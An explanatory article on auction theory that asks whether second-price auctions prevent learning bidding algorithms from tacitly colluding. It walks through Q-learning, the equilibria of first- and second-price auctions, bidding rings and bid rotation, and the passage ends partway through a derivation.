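# Does the Second-Price Auction Stop Learning Bidders from Colluding?

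## The two auction rules and bidders that learn from results

In a sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins the item, and no bidder sees the others' bids before the sale. The two best-known versions differ only in the price. The winner pays their own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction, which is also called a Vickrey auction after William Vickrey, who analysed it in 1961. Online platforms use both rules to sell advertising space. One advertiser may compete in thousands of these auctions a day and often leaves the bidding to software.

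A bidder in a second-price auction can never do better than to bid what the item is worth to them, while a bidder in a first-price auction gains by bidding less. Bidding algorithms learn from their own results and never see what the item is worth to their rivals. Does the difference between the two rules stop these algorithms from settling on low bids together at the seller's expense?

### What the winner pays

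The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the background paper to that year's economics prize, describes the case Vickrey studied. Each bidder has a private value, which is what the item is worth to her, and only she knows it. Suppose Anna's private value is 10 and Ben's is 6. Anna wins in every row below, but her profit (her value minus the price) varies a lot.

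| Rule and bids | Anna bids | Ben bids | Anna pays | Anna's profit | Ben's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, both bid their values | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| First-price, both bid their values | 10 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| First-price, both bid below their values | 7 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

Truthful bidding means bidding exactly one's private value. It works well for Anna in the second-price auction because her bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays. She would also have won at a price of 6 if she had bid 8 or 50, but if she had bid 5, she would have lost the auction and missed a profit of 4. Economists call truthful bidding weakly dominant here because it is never worse than any other bid, whatever the rivals do, and is sometimes better.

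In the first-price auction a truthful winner earns nothing, so bidders bid below their value to keep a profit if they win, which is called bid shading. Choosing how far below is harder, because a lower bid increases the profit from winning but reduces the chance of winning. When Anna bid 7 against Ben's 5, she paid almost 2 more than she had to, but a bid of 4 would have lost. Her best bid depends on Ben's bid, which she cannot see.

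Since each bidder's best choice depends on the other's, theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no bidder gains by changing alone. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) simulates a small market in which two bidders both value the item at 1 in every auction. They bid in steps of 0.05, from 0.05 to 0.95, and a random draw settles ties. If both bid 0.30 under the first-price rule, each wins half the time and earns 0.70 when it wins, an average of 0.35. If one of them raises its bid to 0.35, it wins every time and earns 0.65. So a pair of bids at 0.30 is not an equilibrium, and bidders have the same incentive to go one step higher until the bids are close to the top. A later survey, *Market Design for AI Algorithms* (Banchio and Skrzypacz), puts the first-price equilibria at 0.90 each and 0.95 each, and the dominant bid in the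 second-price auction at 0.95. In theory, then, the seller collects nearly the full value under either rule. This is the competitive benchmark for judging whether learning algorithms bid low in that market.

The long-standing argument for the second-price rule was that it makes bidders predictable. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (2026) notes that a bidder with no reason to shade, or bid below its value, is easier to forecast. Display advertising has nevertheless moved to first-price auctions. Google Ad Manager, Google's marketplace for advertising space on websites, switched in March 2019.

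### How an algorithm learns to bid

Anna could calculate an equilibrium bid only if she knew something about Ben, such as the range his value might come from. A learning algorithm starts without that information. It repeatedly chooses a bid, records what it earned, and revises its estimate for that bid. It doesn't use the argument for truthful bidding, so if it ends up bidding truthfully, it does so because truthful bids earned more when it tried them.

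Most simulations of algorithmic collusion use Q-learning, a method that Watkins proposed in 1989. (There is no evidence that firms use it widely to set prices, as *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out, which is a standing reason for care with the simulation results.) In its plainest form, Q-learning keeps one number for each possible bid, an estimate of what that bid earns. After each auction it moves the estimate for the bid it just made part of the way towards the result:

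new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × reward

The learning rate, λ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves toward each new reward. Say the item is worth 1 and the algorithm wins a first-price auction with a bid of 0.30, for a reward of 0.70. If its old estimate of what this bid earns was also 0.30, and the learning rate is 0.05, the new estimate is 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.32. If the same bid loses next time, the reward is zero and the estimate falls to 0.304. If the bid keeps winning half its auctions, the estimate will eventually hover around 0.35. At this learning rate, a result loses half its influence after about fourteen further tries of the same bid. The algorithm updates the estimate for a bid only when it makes that bid, so the estimate for a bid it has abandoned can stay out of date indefinitely.

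The full version of Q-learning adds a term for the future:

new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × (reward + γ × highest current estimate)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much a payoff in the next auction counts relative to the same payoff now. With this term, an estimate covers earnings from the current auction and all later ones. At γ = 0.99, an average of 0.35 in every auction from now on adds up to 0.35 ÷ 0.01 = 35. A single result now barely changes an estimate. If an estimate of 35 is also the highest, a win at 0.30 raises it to 35.0175 and a loss lowers it to 34.9825.

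For an algorithm with no memory of past auctions, the future term at any moment is the same for every bid. It can still distort the comparison between bids, because an abandoned bid keeps the future term from the last time the algorithm used it. If the market was more profitable then, the old bid can look better than it now is.

Some algorithms do have a memory. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) studied sellers rather than bidders, and gave each algorithm a separate set of estimates for every combination of recent prices. Such an algorithm can learn to price high after a rival prices high, and low after a rival prices low. An algorithm without memory has only one set of estimates, so its next move cannot depend directly on what the rival just did.

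An algorithm that always made the bid with the highest estimate could keep repeating the first one that went well, so the designer adds random exploration. Under the most common scheme, the algorithm picks a bid at random with a small probability ε and otherwise makes the bid with the highest estimate. Banchio and Skrzypacz started ε at 0.025 and let it shrink. In a separate check, they held it at 0.001, or one random pick per thousand auctions on average. They also set the initial estimates higher than any bid could earn. Each bid's estimate then falls as the algorithm uses it, so the algorithm moves on to bids it has not yet tried.

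Under certain conditions, a single Q-learner in a stable environment will find the best policy. Calvano and colleagues explain that this guarantee does not extend to two Q-learners bidding against each other, because each is part of the other's environment and both keep changing. Some other methods do have guarantees against changing opponents. Regret-minimising algorithms, for example, earn a long-run average payoff at least as high as that of the best fixed bid in hindsight.

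### What the algorithm sees after each auction

The updates above use own-result feedback, where the algorithm learns only what its own bid earned. With full feedback, it also learns what every other bid it could have made would have earned, so it can update all its estimates at once. Researchers call the first kind of updating asynchronous and the second synchronous.

Suppose an algorithm values the item at 1, bids 0.30 and loses to a bid of 0.40. If it sees only its own result, it learns just that 0.30 earned nothing. If the seller also reveals the 0.40, the algorithm can work out what other bids would have earned. Under the first-price rule, a bid of 0.45 would have earned 0.55, a bid of 0.95 would have earned 0.05, and any bid under 0.40 would have earned nothing. Under the second-price rule, every bid from 0.45 upwards would have earned 0.60.

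Sellers choose how much of this to disclose. When Google Ad Manager switched to first-price auctions, it also began to tell buyers the minimum bid that would have won, which is enough for full feedback. Disclosure can also be partial, as in *Online Bidding for Contextual First-Price Auctions with Budgets under One-Sided Information Feedback* (2026), where the bidder sees the competing bid only after a loss. A second-price auction is lopsided the other way, since the winner learns the runner-up bid from the price and the loser may learn only that it lost. Disclosure matters only if the bidding software uses it. An algorithm that updates only its estimate of the value of the bid it made uses own-result feedback, however much the seller publishes.

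### Agreement, punishment and drift

Suppose a seller expects bids near 0.95 but keeps getting bids near 0.30. The bidders may have agreed to bid low, which is explicit collusion, the main target of competition law. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, reviews the American and European rules and finds that both require an agreement between competitors. Plaintiffs who have proved one in court have almost always had evidence of communication. He concludes that algorithms that reach high prices with no human involvement break no American law. Sethi (2026) disputes this in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, arguing that the reasons for tolerating unspoken coordination between companies don't apply to algorithms, and that existing antitrust law can cover them.

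Bidders can also keep each other's bids low without communicating, through a scheme of reward and punishment. Harrington's example uses prices, but the same scheme works with bids. Each bidder bids 0.30 for as long as both have done so, and if either ever bids more, both bid 0.95 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, keeping to 0.30 is worth 35 to each bidder under the first-price rule. A bidder who bids 0.35 instead earns 0.65 once and then an average of 0.025 per auction, worth about 3.1 in total. Each bidder therefore does better by keeping to 0.30, because a higher bid would be punished. Harrington defines collusion by this link between present conduct and rivals' later conduct, and treats high prices only as its result.

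The remaining possibility is that the learning process has drifted to low bids without anyone enforcing them. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak in which Q-learning firms chose how much to produce. The firms cut output, which pushes prices up, and they cut it even further when the algorithms had no memory and no concern for the future, conditions that rule out collusion through punishment. Calvano and colleagues suspect that the algorithms failed to learn the best strategy. A later paper, *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023), calls such outcomes "spurious" collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, in a pricing model, Q-learners lock in high prices permanently with positive probability, and that the strategies sustaining those prices need not include punishment.

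Even when researchers can inspect the algorithms, it is difficult to tell whether a punishment scheme sustains high prices or the algorithms merely drifted to them. In their 2020 experiments, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its own price, and then both prices climbed back, which they interpreted as punishment followed by a return to cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt the market, trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms and then switched the learning off. They found the same reaction to a price cut in 1,013 pairs, but in 960 pairs the rival also cut its price when they forced a price *increase*. They then calculated the most profitable way to deviate against each trained partner, and it raised profits by 17.5% on average. The punishment therefore did not deter cheating,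 and high prices lasted because the algorithms never tried the profitable deviation. These results come from one simulated pricing market, not an auction, but they show that a price war after a deviation is weak evidence of a punishment scheme unless the researcher has also checked that no deviation is profitable.

These disagreements extend to the meaning of "collusion". Harrington, and Calvano and colleagues in 2020, use the word only for conduct sustained by reward and punishment. Banchio and Skrzypacz write of tacit collusion between algorithms that keep no history and so cannot carry out a threat. In this broader sense, tacit collusion means bids that stay below the competitive level without agreement or communication, which includes both the unspoken scheme and the drift.

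Bid suppression is a broader term still. Rawat (2023), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, uses it for a gap between actual and competitive revenue, without presuming a cause. It covers agreements, schemes and drift, as well as cases unrelated to coordination, such as an advertiser bidding low to make a limited budget last. Rawat chose the neutral term because poor exploration, careful budgeting and learned punishment can all reduce the seller's revenue by the same amount.

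The size of a shortfall also depends on the bidders' goals. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* examines advertisers who maximise their return on investment (profit per dollar spent) rather than total profit. In equilibrium, such bidders pay the seller less under the first-price rule than under the second-price rule, and the study's learning algorithms moved towards that equilibrium. Their bids would look suppressed against a benchmark that assumes bidders maximise profit, even though each bidder was only pursuing its own goal.

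## Theory of a single auction: Vickrey's proof and the equilibria of each rule

A researcher needs to know what competitive bids would be before saying that algorithms bid too low. The theory of a single auction gives those bids for bidders who maximise profit. A theorist can work them out by considering one bidder alone under the second-price rule, but has to solve for all the bidders' behaviour together under the first-price rule.

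### Truthful bidding, case by case

Suppose again that Anna values the item at 10 and is choosing between bids of 7, 10 and 13 in a second-price auction. Only her rivals' highest bid matters to her, because it determines whether she wins and what she pays. The table gives her profit in each case.

| Highest rival bid | Anna bids 7 | Anna bids 10 | Anna bids 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | wins, 5 | wins, 5 | wins, 5 |
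| 8 | loses, 0 | wins, 2 | wins, 2 |
| 12 | loses, 0 | loses, 0 | wins, −2 |
| 15 | loses, 0 | loses, 0 | loses, 0 |

Bidding 7 instead of 10 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 7 and 10, and then Anna misses a purchase that would have made her a profit. Bidding 13 instead of 10 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between 10 and 13, and then she pays more than the item is worth to her. The same reasoning applies to any bid below or above her value.

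Truthful bidding is therefore weakly dominant. A strictly dominant strategy would beat every alternative in every row of the table. Hartline (2013), in the textbook chapter *Equilibrium*, illustrates strict dominance with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each decide whether to confess. A prisoner who confesses goes free instead of serving one year if the other stays silent, and serves five years instead of ten if the other confesses. A prisoner who could try each option a few times would therefore notice that confessing is better. Anna might not notice a difference between bidding 7 and bidding 10, since both bids earn her the same in three of the four rows.

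Because of these ties, bidding a little too low costs very little. Suppose Anna's value is 0.8 and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A truthful bid earns her 0.32 per auction on average. Bidding 0.7 changes the result only in the 10% of auctions where the highest rival bid is between 0.7 and 0.8, and in those she gives up an average profit of 0.05. The lower bid therefore costs her 0.005 per auction, less than 2% of her profit. It costs her nothing if her rivals never bid above 0.7.

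### What Vickrey's paper proves

Vickrey gave the argument for truthful bidding in a single paragraph of *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), without a formal theorem. In an ascending auction, bidding stops at about the second-highest value. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody accepts it. Vickrey observed that an ordinary sealed tender is equivalent to a Dutch auction. He looked for a sealed-bid procedure equivalent to the ascending auction, and found that he could get one by charging the winner the second-highest bid. He thought it obvious that each bidder should then bid the item's full value.

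In the same passage, Vickrey twice sets aside collusion among the bidders. He needs to, because he takes the rivals' bids as given and works out what one bidder should do. If Anna values the item at 10 and Ben at 6, and Ben agrees to bid 0, Anna pays 0 instead of 6. Ben gives up nothing, since he would have lost anyway, and Anna could share the saving with him. Software could make such deals too. In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) show that if users let their bidding agents pay one another, a second-price seller's revenue can fall to almost nothing.

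Vickrey was mainly interested in getting the item to whoever valued it most. He did not claim that truthful bidding was the second-price auction's only equilibrium. He considered charging the third-highest bid instead, but found that this would be no better, because bidders would bid above their values and the best bid would again depend on what rivals did. He also worried that a seller might plant a false bid just below the top one, and suggested that a trusted third party collect and certify the bids.

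### How far to shade in a first-price auction

The best first-price bid depends on what rivals bid, so the theory needs an assumption about what bidders believe. Usually, it assumes that each bidder knows their own value and the distribution of rivals' values. A strategy is a rule for turning a value into a bid. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, the version of Nash equilibrium for this setting, no bidder can raise their expected profit by switching to another rule.

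Take two bidders whose values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Hartline finds the equilibrium by guessing it and then checking the guess. Suppose Ben bids half his value. If Anna has value v and bids b, she wins when Ben's value is below 2b, which has probability 2b for any bid up to 0.5. Her expected profit is

(v − b) × 2b

The derivative, 2v − 4b, is zero at b = v/2, so Anna's best reply is to bid half her value too. The same calculation applies to Ben, which confirms the guess. If Anna's value is 0.8, for example, she earns 0.32 on average by bidding 0.4, and 0.30 by bidding 0.3 or 0.5.

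With n bidders, suppose every rival bids (n − 1)/n times their value. Anna's bid of b beats any one rival with probability nb/(n − 1), and beats all of them with that probability raised to the power n − 1. Leaving out constants, she maximises

(v − b) × bⁿ⁻¹

Setting the derivative to zero gives (n − 1)(v − b) = b, so her best bid is (n − 1)/n times her value. Five bidders would each bid 80% of their value, and ten would each bid 90%. Vickrey gives this formula in his 1961 paper.

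*Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) extends the method to other distributions of values by looking for the strategy at which a bidder never gains from making the bid meant for a different value. Under this strategy, each bidder bids the average of the highest rival value, given that it is below their own. For two bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a bidder with value v therefore bids v/2.

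These formulas work only if the rivals follow them too. If Ben bids a quarter of his value, he never bids more than 0.25. Anna, whose value is 0.8, should then bid just over 0.25 rather than 0.4, and she will win every time. In a second-price auction, she would have no reason to change her bid from 0.8, whatever Ben did.

### Why the seller can expect the same revenue

In the two-bidder example, the seller earns an average of 1/3 under either rule. The second-price auction brings in the lower value, which averages 1/3, and the first-price auction brings in half of the higher value, which itself averages 2/3. This is a case of revenue equivalence. Hartline derives the general result by showing that, in equilibrium, a bidder's average payment depends only on how their chance of winning rises with their value and on what they would pay if their value were zero. So if two auctions always choose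 the same winner as each other, and a bidder with zero value pays nothing in either, they bring in the same average revenue. The spread of prices can still differ, and by Vickrey's formulas the variance of the price with two bidders is four times as high under the second-price rule.

Revenue equivalence implies that if learning algorithms with the same distribution of values pay the seller more under one rule than under the other, they have departed from the standard equilibrium under at least one of them. This inference fails when the bidders' distributions differ, because the two rules can then earn different revenue even in equilibrium. Vickrey worked through a case in which one bidder's value is fixed and known to the rival, while the rival's value can be anywhere between 0 and 1. The first-price auction earns more than the second-price auction if the fixed value is above about 0.43,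 and less if it is below.

### Which rule has many equilibria?

Under the standard assumptions, a second-price auction has many equilibria and a first-price auction has only one, though people often say the reverse.

When bidders' values come independently from the same continuous distribution, the first-price auction has exactly one equilibrium. Hartline first proves that only one equilibrium is possible in which everyone uses the same strategy, then rules out equilibria in which two bidders use different strategies. Suppose Anna bids more than Ben would at every value inside some range, and the same as Ben at both ends. Inside the range, Anna wins more often than Ben would with the same value. In equilibrium, a bidder's expected profit rises with their value at a rate equal to their chance of winning, so Anna's profit must grow by more than Ben's across the range. But at each end they make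 the same bid and have the same chance of winning, so their profits are equal there and must have grown by the same amount, which is a contradiction. If the range runs up to the highest possible value, Ben could copy Anna's top bid, so the contradiction remains. With more than two bidders, Hartline applies the argument to one pair at a time.

*The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) credits the general uniqueness result to a 2013 paper by Chawla and Hartline. *The Price of Stability for First Price Auction* (2022) uses a stronger version, in which any group of bidders with the same distribution of values must bid alike, even if other bidders have different distributions, provided the tie-breaking rule treats the group's members equally. McAdams's *Uniqueness in symmetric first-price auctions with affiliation* (2007) proves a related result for bidders who dislike risk and whose private information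 is positively correlated, considering only strategies in which bids rise with values.

The equilibrium of a first-price auction is often still unique when bidders' values have different distributions. Maskin and Riley (2003), in *Uniqueness of equilibrium in sealed high-bid auctions*, prove this for two bidders, as long as neither bids above their own value and some technical conditions hold. With three or more bidders they need further conditions, such as the same highest possible value for everyone. Even then, bids that have no chance of winning can vary. In one of their examples, the first buyer's value is between 0 and 1 and the second's is between 3 and 4. The second always bids 1 and always wins, so it makes no difference whether the first bids its value or its value squared. Lebrun (2006), in *Uniqueness of the equilibrium in first-price auctions*, proves uniqueness differently, using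 a condition on how the distributions behave near their lowest values. A unique equilibrium can still be hard to find because, according to Lebrun's *A Simple Proof of the Uniqueness of the Equilibrium in First Price Auctions*, an explicit formula for the bids exists only when all the bidders' values have the same distribution.

First-price auctions can have additional equilibria when bidders' values have different distributions and bidders may bid more than the item is worth to them. *Multiple Equilibria in Asymmetric First-Price Auctions* (Kaplan and Zamir, 2011) gives an example with one buyer whose value is between 0 and 5 and another whose value is between 6 and 7. If neither overbids, the seller earns 3.99 on average. In another equilibrium, the seller earns 5 because the stronger buyer always bids 5. The weaker buyer bids 4 plus a fifth of its value, which is nearly always more than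 the item is worth to it. It loses nothing by overbidding because it never wins, but its bids stop the stronger buyer from bidding less. In a third equilibrium, the seller earns 4.27. Both extra equilibria in this example therefore help the seller. Kaplan and Zamir prove that equilibria of this kind cannot occur when all the bidders' values have the same distribution.

Vickrey found a similar family of equilibria in his example with one fixed value, but he doubted that they would last. A bidder who lowers a bid that was too high loses nothing immediately, and the change tends to lead both bidders to bid lower, which benefits them both. This is an early description of bids drifting down without any agreement, although in his example they can fall no further than the equilibrium in which neither bidder overbids. *First Price Auction is 1−1/e² Efficient* (2022) also finds multiple equilibria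 in an example where one bidder's value is always 2, and that bidder wins in all of them, as efficiency requires.

### Low prices in second-price equilibria

The two rules are easiest to compare when the bidders know each other's values. Suppose Anna's value is 10 and Ben's is 6, both bid in whole numbers, and a random draw settles ties. Every row below is a Nash equilibrium.

| Rule | Anna bids | Ben bids | Result |
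|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 6 | 5 | Anna wins and pays 6 |
| First-price | 9 | 8 | Anna wins and pays 9 |
| Second-price | 10 | 6 | Anna wins and pays 6 |
| Second-price | 10 | 9 | Anna wins and pays 9 |
| Second-price | 10 | 0 | Anna wins and pays 0 |
| Second-price | 0 | 12 | Ben wins and pays 0 |

If neither bidder randomises, the price in a first-price equilibrium is 6, 7, 8 or 9. It cannot be lower, because Ben could then profit by matching Anna's bid. Under this rule, Anna pays the same price that Ben has to beat. Under the second-price rule, Anna can pay 0 while Ben faces her bid of 10, so he has no reason to compete.

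Such equilibria also exist when the bidders do not know each other's values. Suppose both values lie between 0 and 1, Anna always bids 1, and Ben always bids 0. Anna always wins, even when Ben values the item more, and she pays the seller nothing. Ben could win only by paying 1, which is at least as much as the item is worth to him. Hartline uses this example, as does *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions* (Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020). Ben never profits, so he would have more reason to go along with this if the two took turns winning, which requires more than one auction.

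There is a continuum of equilibria between this extreme and truthful bidding. Choose any threshold c between 0 and 1. Both bidders bid truthfully when their values are below c. When their values are above it, Anna bids 1 and Ben bids c. Ben cannot profitably beat a bid of 1, and Anna never pays more than c. The price is the lowest of c and the two values, and it averages

(1 − (1 − c)³) ÷ 3

This is 1/3 when c is 1 and everyone bids truthfully. It falls to 0.16 when c is 0.2 and to 0 when c is 0.

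Adding a third bidder rules out the equilibria in the middle of this range. Suppose Cara joins and, like Ben, bids c when her value is above c. Whenever Anna's value is below c and the other two values are above it, Ben and Cara tie at c, and either would do better by bidding slightly more. The extreme case is still an equilibrium, because Ben and Cara can both bid 0 against Anna's constant bid of 1.

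A reserve price, meaning a minimum price set by the seller, removes the extreme case as well. *All equilibria of the Vickrey auction* (Blume and Heidhues, 2004) characterises all the equilibria for three or more bidders with independent private values, and shows that any effective reserve price leaves only one. An example with a reserve of 0.2 shows roughly why. A fifth of the time, Anna's value is below the reserve and she stays out. Ben and Cara can win when she is absent, so they now have a reason to compete, which pushes their bids up towards their values. Anna's constant bid of 1 then becomes risky, because she might win at a price above her own value. The arrangement is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and only truthful bidding remains.

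With only two bidders, the reserve doesn't have this effect. Anna can bid 1 whenever her value is at least 0.2, while Ben bids exactly 0.2 whenever his is. If Anna stays out, Ben has no competitor and no reason to bid more. The seller earns about 0.19 on average, compared with 0.36 if both bid truthfully.

### Do the low equilibria matter?

Theorists usually set these equilibria aside because they depend on weakly dominated bids. Bidding 0 never earns Ben more than bidding his true value, and it would earn him less if Anna ever bid below that value. Hartline points out that if Ben bid truthfully, Anna would no longer want to bid 1 every time. He concludes that we can assume players follow an equilibrium in dominant strategies where a game has one.

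Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2018), in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence*, show that this choice affects how first-price and second-price auctions compare. They rank auctions by revenue guarantee, which is the lowest average revenue an auction can produce for a given distribution of values, whatever information the bidders have. If every equilibrium counts, the first-price auction has a strictly higher guarantee than the second-price auction, which has what they call "bidding ring" equilibria, where one bidder bids high and the others bid zero. If they allow only well-behaved equilibria and information, the two guarantees are equal. Their main results are for items worth the same to every bidder, not for private values, but the bidding-ring equilibria exist in both settings.

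Hartline's argument is convincing for a bidder who can work out which strategies are dominant, but a learning algorithm can learn only from its results. As long as Anna bids 1, Ben's software earns nothing whether it bids 0 or bids truthfully, so it has no evidence that one is better. If Anna's software explored by sometimes bidding low at random, a truthful bid from Ben might win, which could provide that evidence. Theory alone does not settle which equilibrium the two would reach. Feng and colleagues note that the general guarantee for regret-minimising algorithms concerns only their average play and leads to the coarse correlated equilibria, a larger set of outcomes that includes every equilibrium described here.

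The details of a simulated market can also determine which equilibria exist. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's market, both bidders value the item at 1 but can bid no more than 0.95. Under the second-price rule, a bidder facing a bid of 0.95 can match it, win half the time and earn 0.025 on average. This eliminates the low-price equilibria, so the only one left is for both to bid 0.95. The first-price auction has two equilibria, one with both bidding 0.90 and one with both bidding 0.95, because the allowed bids are 0.05 apart. If both bid 0.90, each earns 0.05 on average, and a bidder who moved up to 0.95 would win every time but still earn 0.05. So the common belief about the two rules happens to be right in this market, although the two first-price equilibria are only one step apart. Neither rule has an equilibrium with bids near 0.30, so if learning algorithms settle there, the equilibria of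 a single auction cannot be the reason.

### What a bidder has to know

To bid well in a second-price auction, Anna needs to know her own value and the payment rule, but nothing about her rivals. Vickrey considered this one of the rule's main advantages, since bidders would no longer spend time and money studying the market. He also expected the saving to attract more bidders.

Bidding software may have less information than that. Feng and colleagues allow for learners that are not told which auction format the seller uses. How quickly such a learner learns the effects of the payment rule depends on its rivals' bids. Suppose Anna's software tries bids of 7, 10 and 13 while Ben keeps bidding 5. In a first-price auction, it earns 3, 0 and −3, so it learns immediately that lower bids are better. In a second-price auction, it earns 5 every time. It will learn that 7 is too low only when Ben bids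 between 7 and 10, which may rarely happen if his software has also settled on low bids.

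## Theory of repeated auctions: cartels and turn-taking

In the equilibrium of a second-price auction where the winner pays least, Anna bids high, Ben bids zero and the seller earns nothing. Ben earns nothing either, so he would want something in return for staying out. Anna could pay him, as members of a cartel do, or let him win the next auction. Economists have worked out when bidders would keep to each arrangement rather than cheat. They usually find that deliberate, far-sighted bidders can exploit the second-price rule more easily than the first-price rule.

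### The temptation to cheat

A bidding ring is a group of bidders who agree not to compete with one another. Suppose Anna values an item at 10 and Ben values it at 8. They form a ring against Cara, an outsider who bids 5. All bids are whole numbers.

Under the second-price rule, Ben stays out and Anna bids 10, as she would without the ring. She pays 5 instead of 8. To win by breaking the agreement, Ben would have to outbid her and pay 10 for something worth 8 to him.

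Under the first-price rule, the ring saves money only if Anna bids less than she otherwise would. A bid of 6 is enough to beat Cara, but Ben could then win with a bid of 7 and make a profit of 1. Anna can protect herself by bidding 8, which is about what she would have paid without the ring.

Robinson's *Collusion and the Choice of Auction* (1985) found that cartels are stable in open ascending auctions but not in first-price ones. He thought this might help explain why sellers use the first-price rule so often. Ascending auctions resemble second-price auctions in this respect, because the cartel's chosen winner can bid up to full value against a member who breaks the agreement.

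### How a ring divides the gains

A ring also has to find out which member values the item most, and its members have reason to exaggerate. For *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions*, Graham and Marshall (1987) interviewed people who regularly joined rings and auctioneers who regularly fought them. A retired auctioneer said that in 40 years he had yet to attend an auction without a ring. Rings usually bought the item through one bidder, then held a private auction among their members, called a knockout, and split the gains.

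In Graham and Marshall's model, the ring holds the knockout before the main auction. An outside agent first pays every member a fixed sum. The members then send the agent sealed reports of their values, and only the member with the highest report bids seriously in the main auction. If that member wins, it pays the seller the auction price. If the second-highest report in the ring is above that price, the winner also pays the agent the difference.

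In the example, Anna pays 5 to the seller and 3 to the agent. Her total is 8, the same as without a ring, so Vickrey's argument for truthful bidding applies to her report. The agent sets the fixed payments so that it breaks even on average. Money that would have gone to the seller goes to the ring's members instead. Each member's expected profit rises with the size of the ring, so members have a reason to invite every bidder to join.

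The seller can respond with a higher reserve price. Suppose there are two bidders, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the item is worth nothing to the seller. If the bidders compete, the best reserve is 0.50 and the seller earns about 0.42 on average. If they form a ring, the price equals the reserve, r, whenever at least one value is above it, so the seller earns

r × (1 − r²)

This is highest, at 0.38, when the reserve is about 0.58. Without a reserve, the same ring would pay nothing. A good reserve therefore prevents most of the damage, but the seller must know how values are distributed to choose one.

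A cartel can do much better if its members can pay each other. *Bidding rings* (McAfee and McMillan, 1992) compares a strong cartel, which can make such payments and keep out newcomers, with a weak cartel, which cannot pay its members. The strong cartel in effect auctions the item again among its members. The weak cartel's best option is for all members to submit the same bid and have the seller's tie-break determine the winner, even though the item will often go to a member who does not value it most.

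### When a ring can control its members' bids

The first-price auction's advantage in deterring collusion depends on ring members being free to cheat. Marshall and Marx (2006), in *Bidder collusion*, distinguish rings that can only recommend bids from rings that can control them. A ring that can only recommend bids can still eliminate all competition among its members in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price auction, because if only the chosen winner bids seriously, another member will sometimes want to outbid it.

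Such a ring can still make a small profit under the first-price rule by keeping its members unsure of one another's bids. Marshall and Marx give an example with two members who both value the item at 1, an outsider whose value is below 0.8, and bids in steps of 0.1. If the members compete, their joint profit is at most 0.10. If the ring instead tells each member at random to bid 0.8 or 0.9, their joint profit rises to about 0.13. A member told to bid 0.8 does not know which bid its partner was given, and would gain nothing on average by bidding 0.9. Under the second-price rule, a ring would make more than 0.20 because it would pay only the outsider's bid.

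The difference narrows if the ring submits the bids itself, as one program bidding for several advertisers could. A ring with this control can eliminate competition among its members under the first-price rule too, if they all gain from joining. Marshall and Marx confirm that they do when a ring of two faces one outsider and values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If members can place extra bids under false names, the ring's control is incomplete, and first-price rings become less profitable while second-price rings are unaffected.

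False names can also let a member of a second-price ring avoid paying the ring. Many of the cartels that prosecutors have caught collected money only from the member who won. In 2009, Marshall and Marx showed in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* that such a ring cannot capture the full gains from collusion if the seller hides who has registered and lets bidders register under several identities. A member can tell the ring that he has a very high value, so that the others stay out, and then win under an identity the ring doesn't recognise and pay it nothing. If the ring can collect from every member before the auction, hiding identities does not help the seller.

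They also cite a 1985 timber auction in which three companies agreed that one would win and share the logs. The winner never shared them, and the head of one of the cheated companies became the government's main witness.

### Taking turns instead of paying

Bidders who meet repeatedly can also compensate each other through bid rotation, in which they take turns to win. A bidder who stays out today gets a cheap item later. Aoyagi (2007) describes this as a transfer of future profits within the cartel, with no money exchanged. The cartel enforces the rotation by threatening to return to competitive bidding if anyone wins out of turn.

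The threat works only if bidders care enough about the future. Banchio and Skrzypacz calculate the minimum discount factor, γ, for two schemes under both auction rules. They use the market from their simulations, where the item is worth 1 to both bidders and there are m equally spaced possible bids. For bids from 0.05 to 0.95, m is 19. After any detected cheating, both bidders bid 0.95 forever and each earn an average of 0.025 per auction.

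**Both bid the minimum.** In the simplest scheme, both bid 0.05 every time and the tie-break picks the winner. Each earns 0.475 on average. A first-price bidder who cheats by bidding 0.10 wins for certain and earns 0.90, a gain of 0.425 over what the scheme would have paid. From the next auction on, that bidder loses 0.45 each time, because its average profit falls from 0.475 to 0.025. The scheme holds if the later losses outweigh the immediate gain:

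0.45 × γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 0.425

This requires γ to be at least 0.49. In a second-price auction, the bidder who cheats would pay only the rival's bid of 0.05 and earn 0.95. The immediate gain is then 0.475, and the minimum γ rises to 0.51.

The general formulas come from the same comparison. It helps to measure profit in steps of 1/(m + 1), the distance between neighbouring bids. Each bidder then earns m/2 per auction under the scheme and 1/2 under the punishment, while a first-price cheat earns m − 1 once. The condition is

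m/(2(1 − γ)) ≥ (m − 1) + γ/(2(1 − γ))

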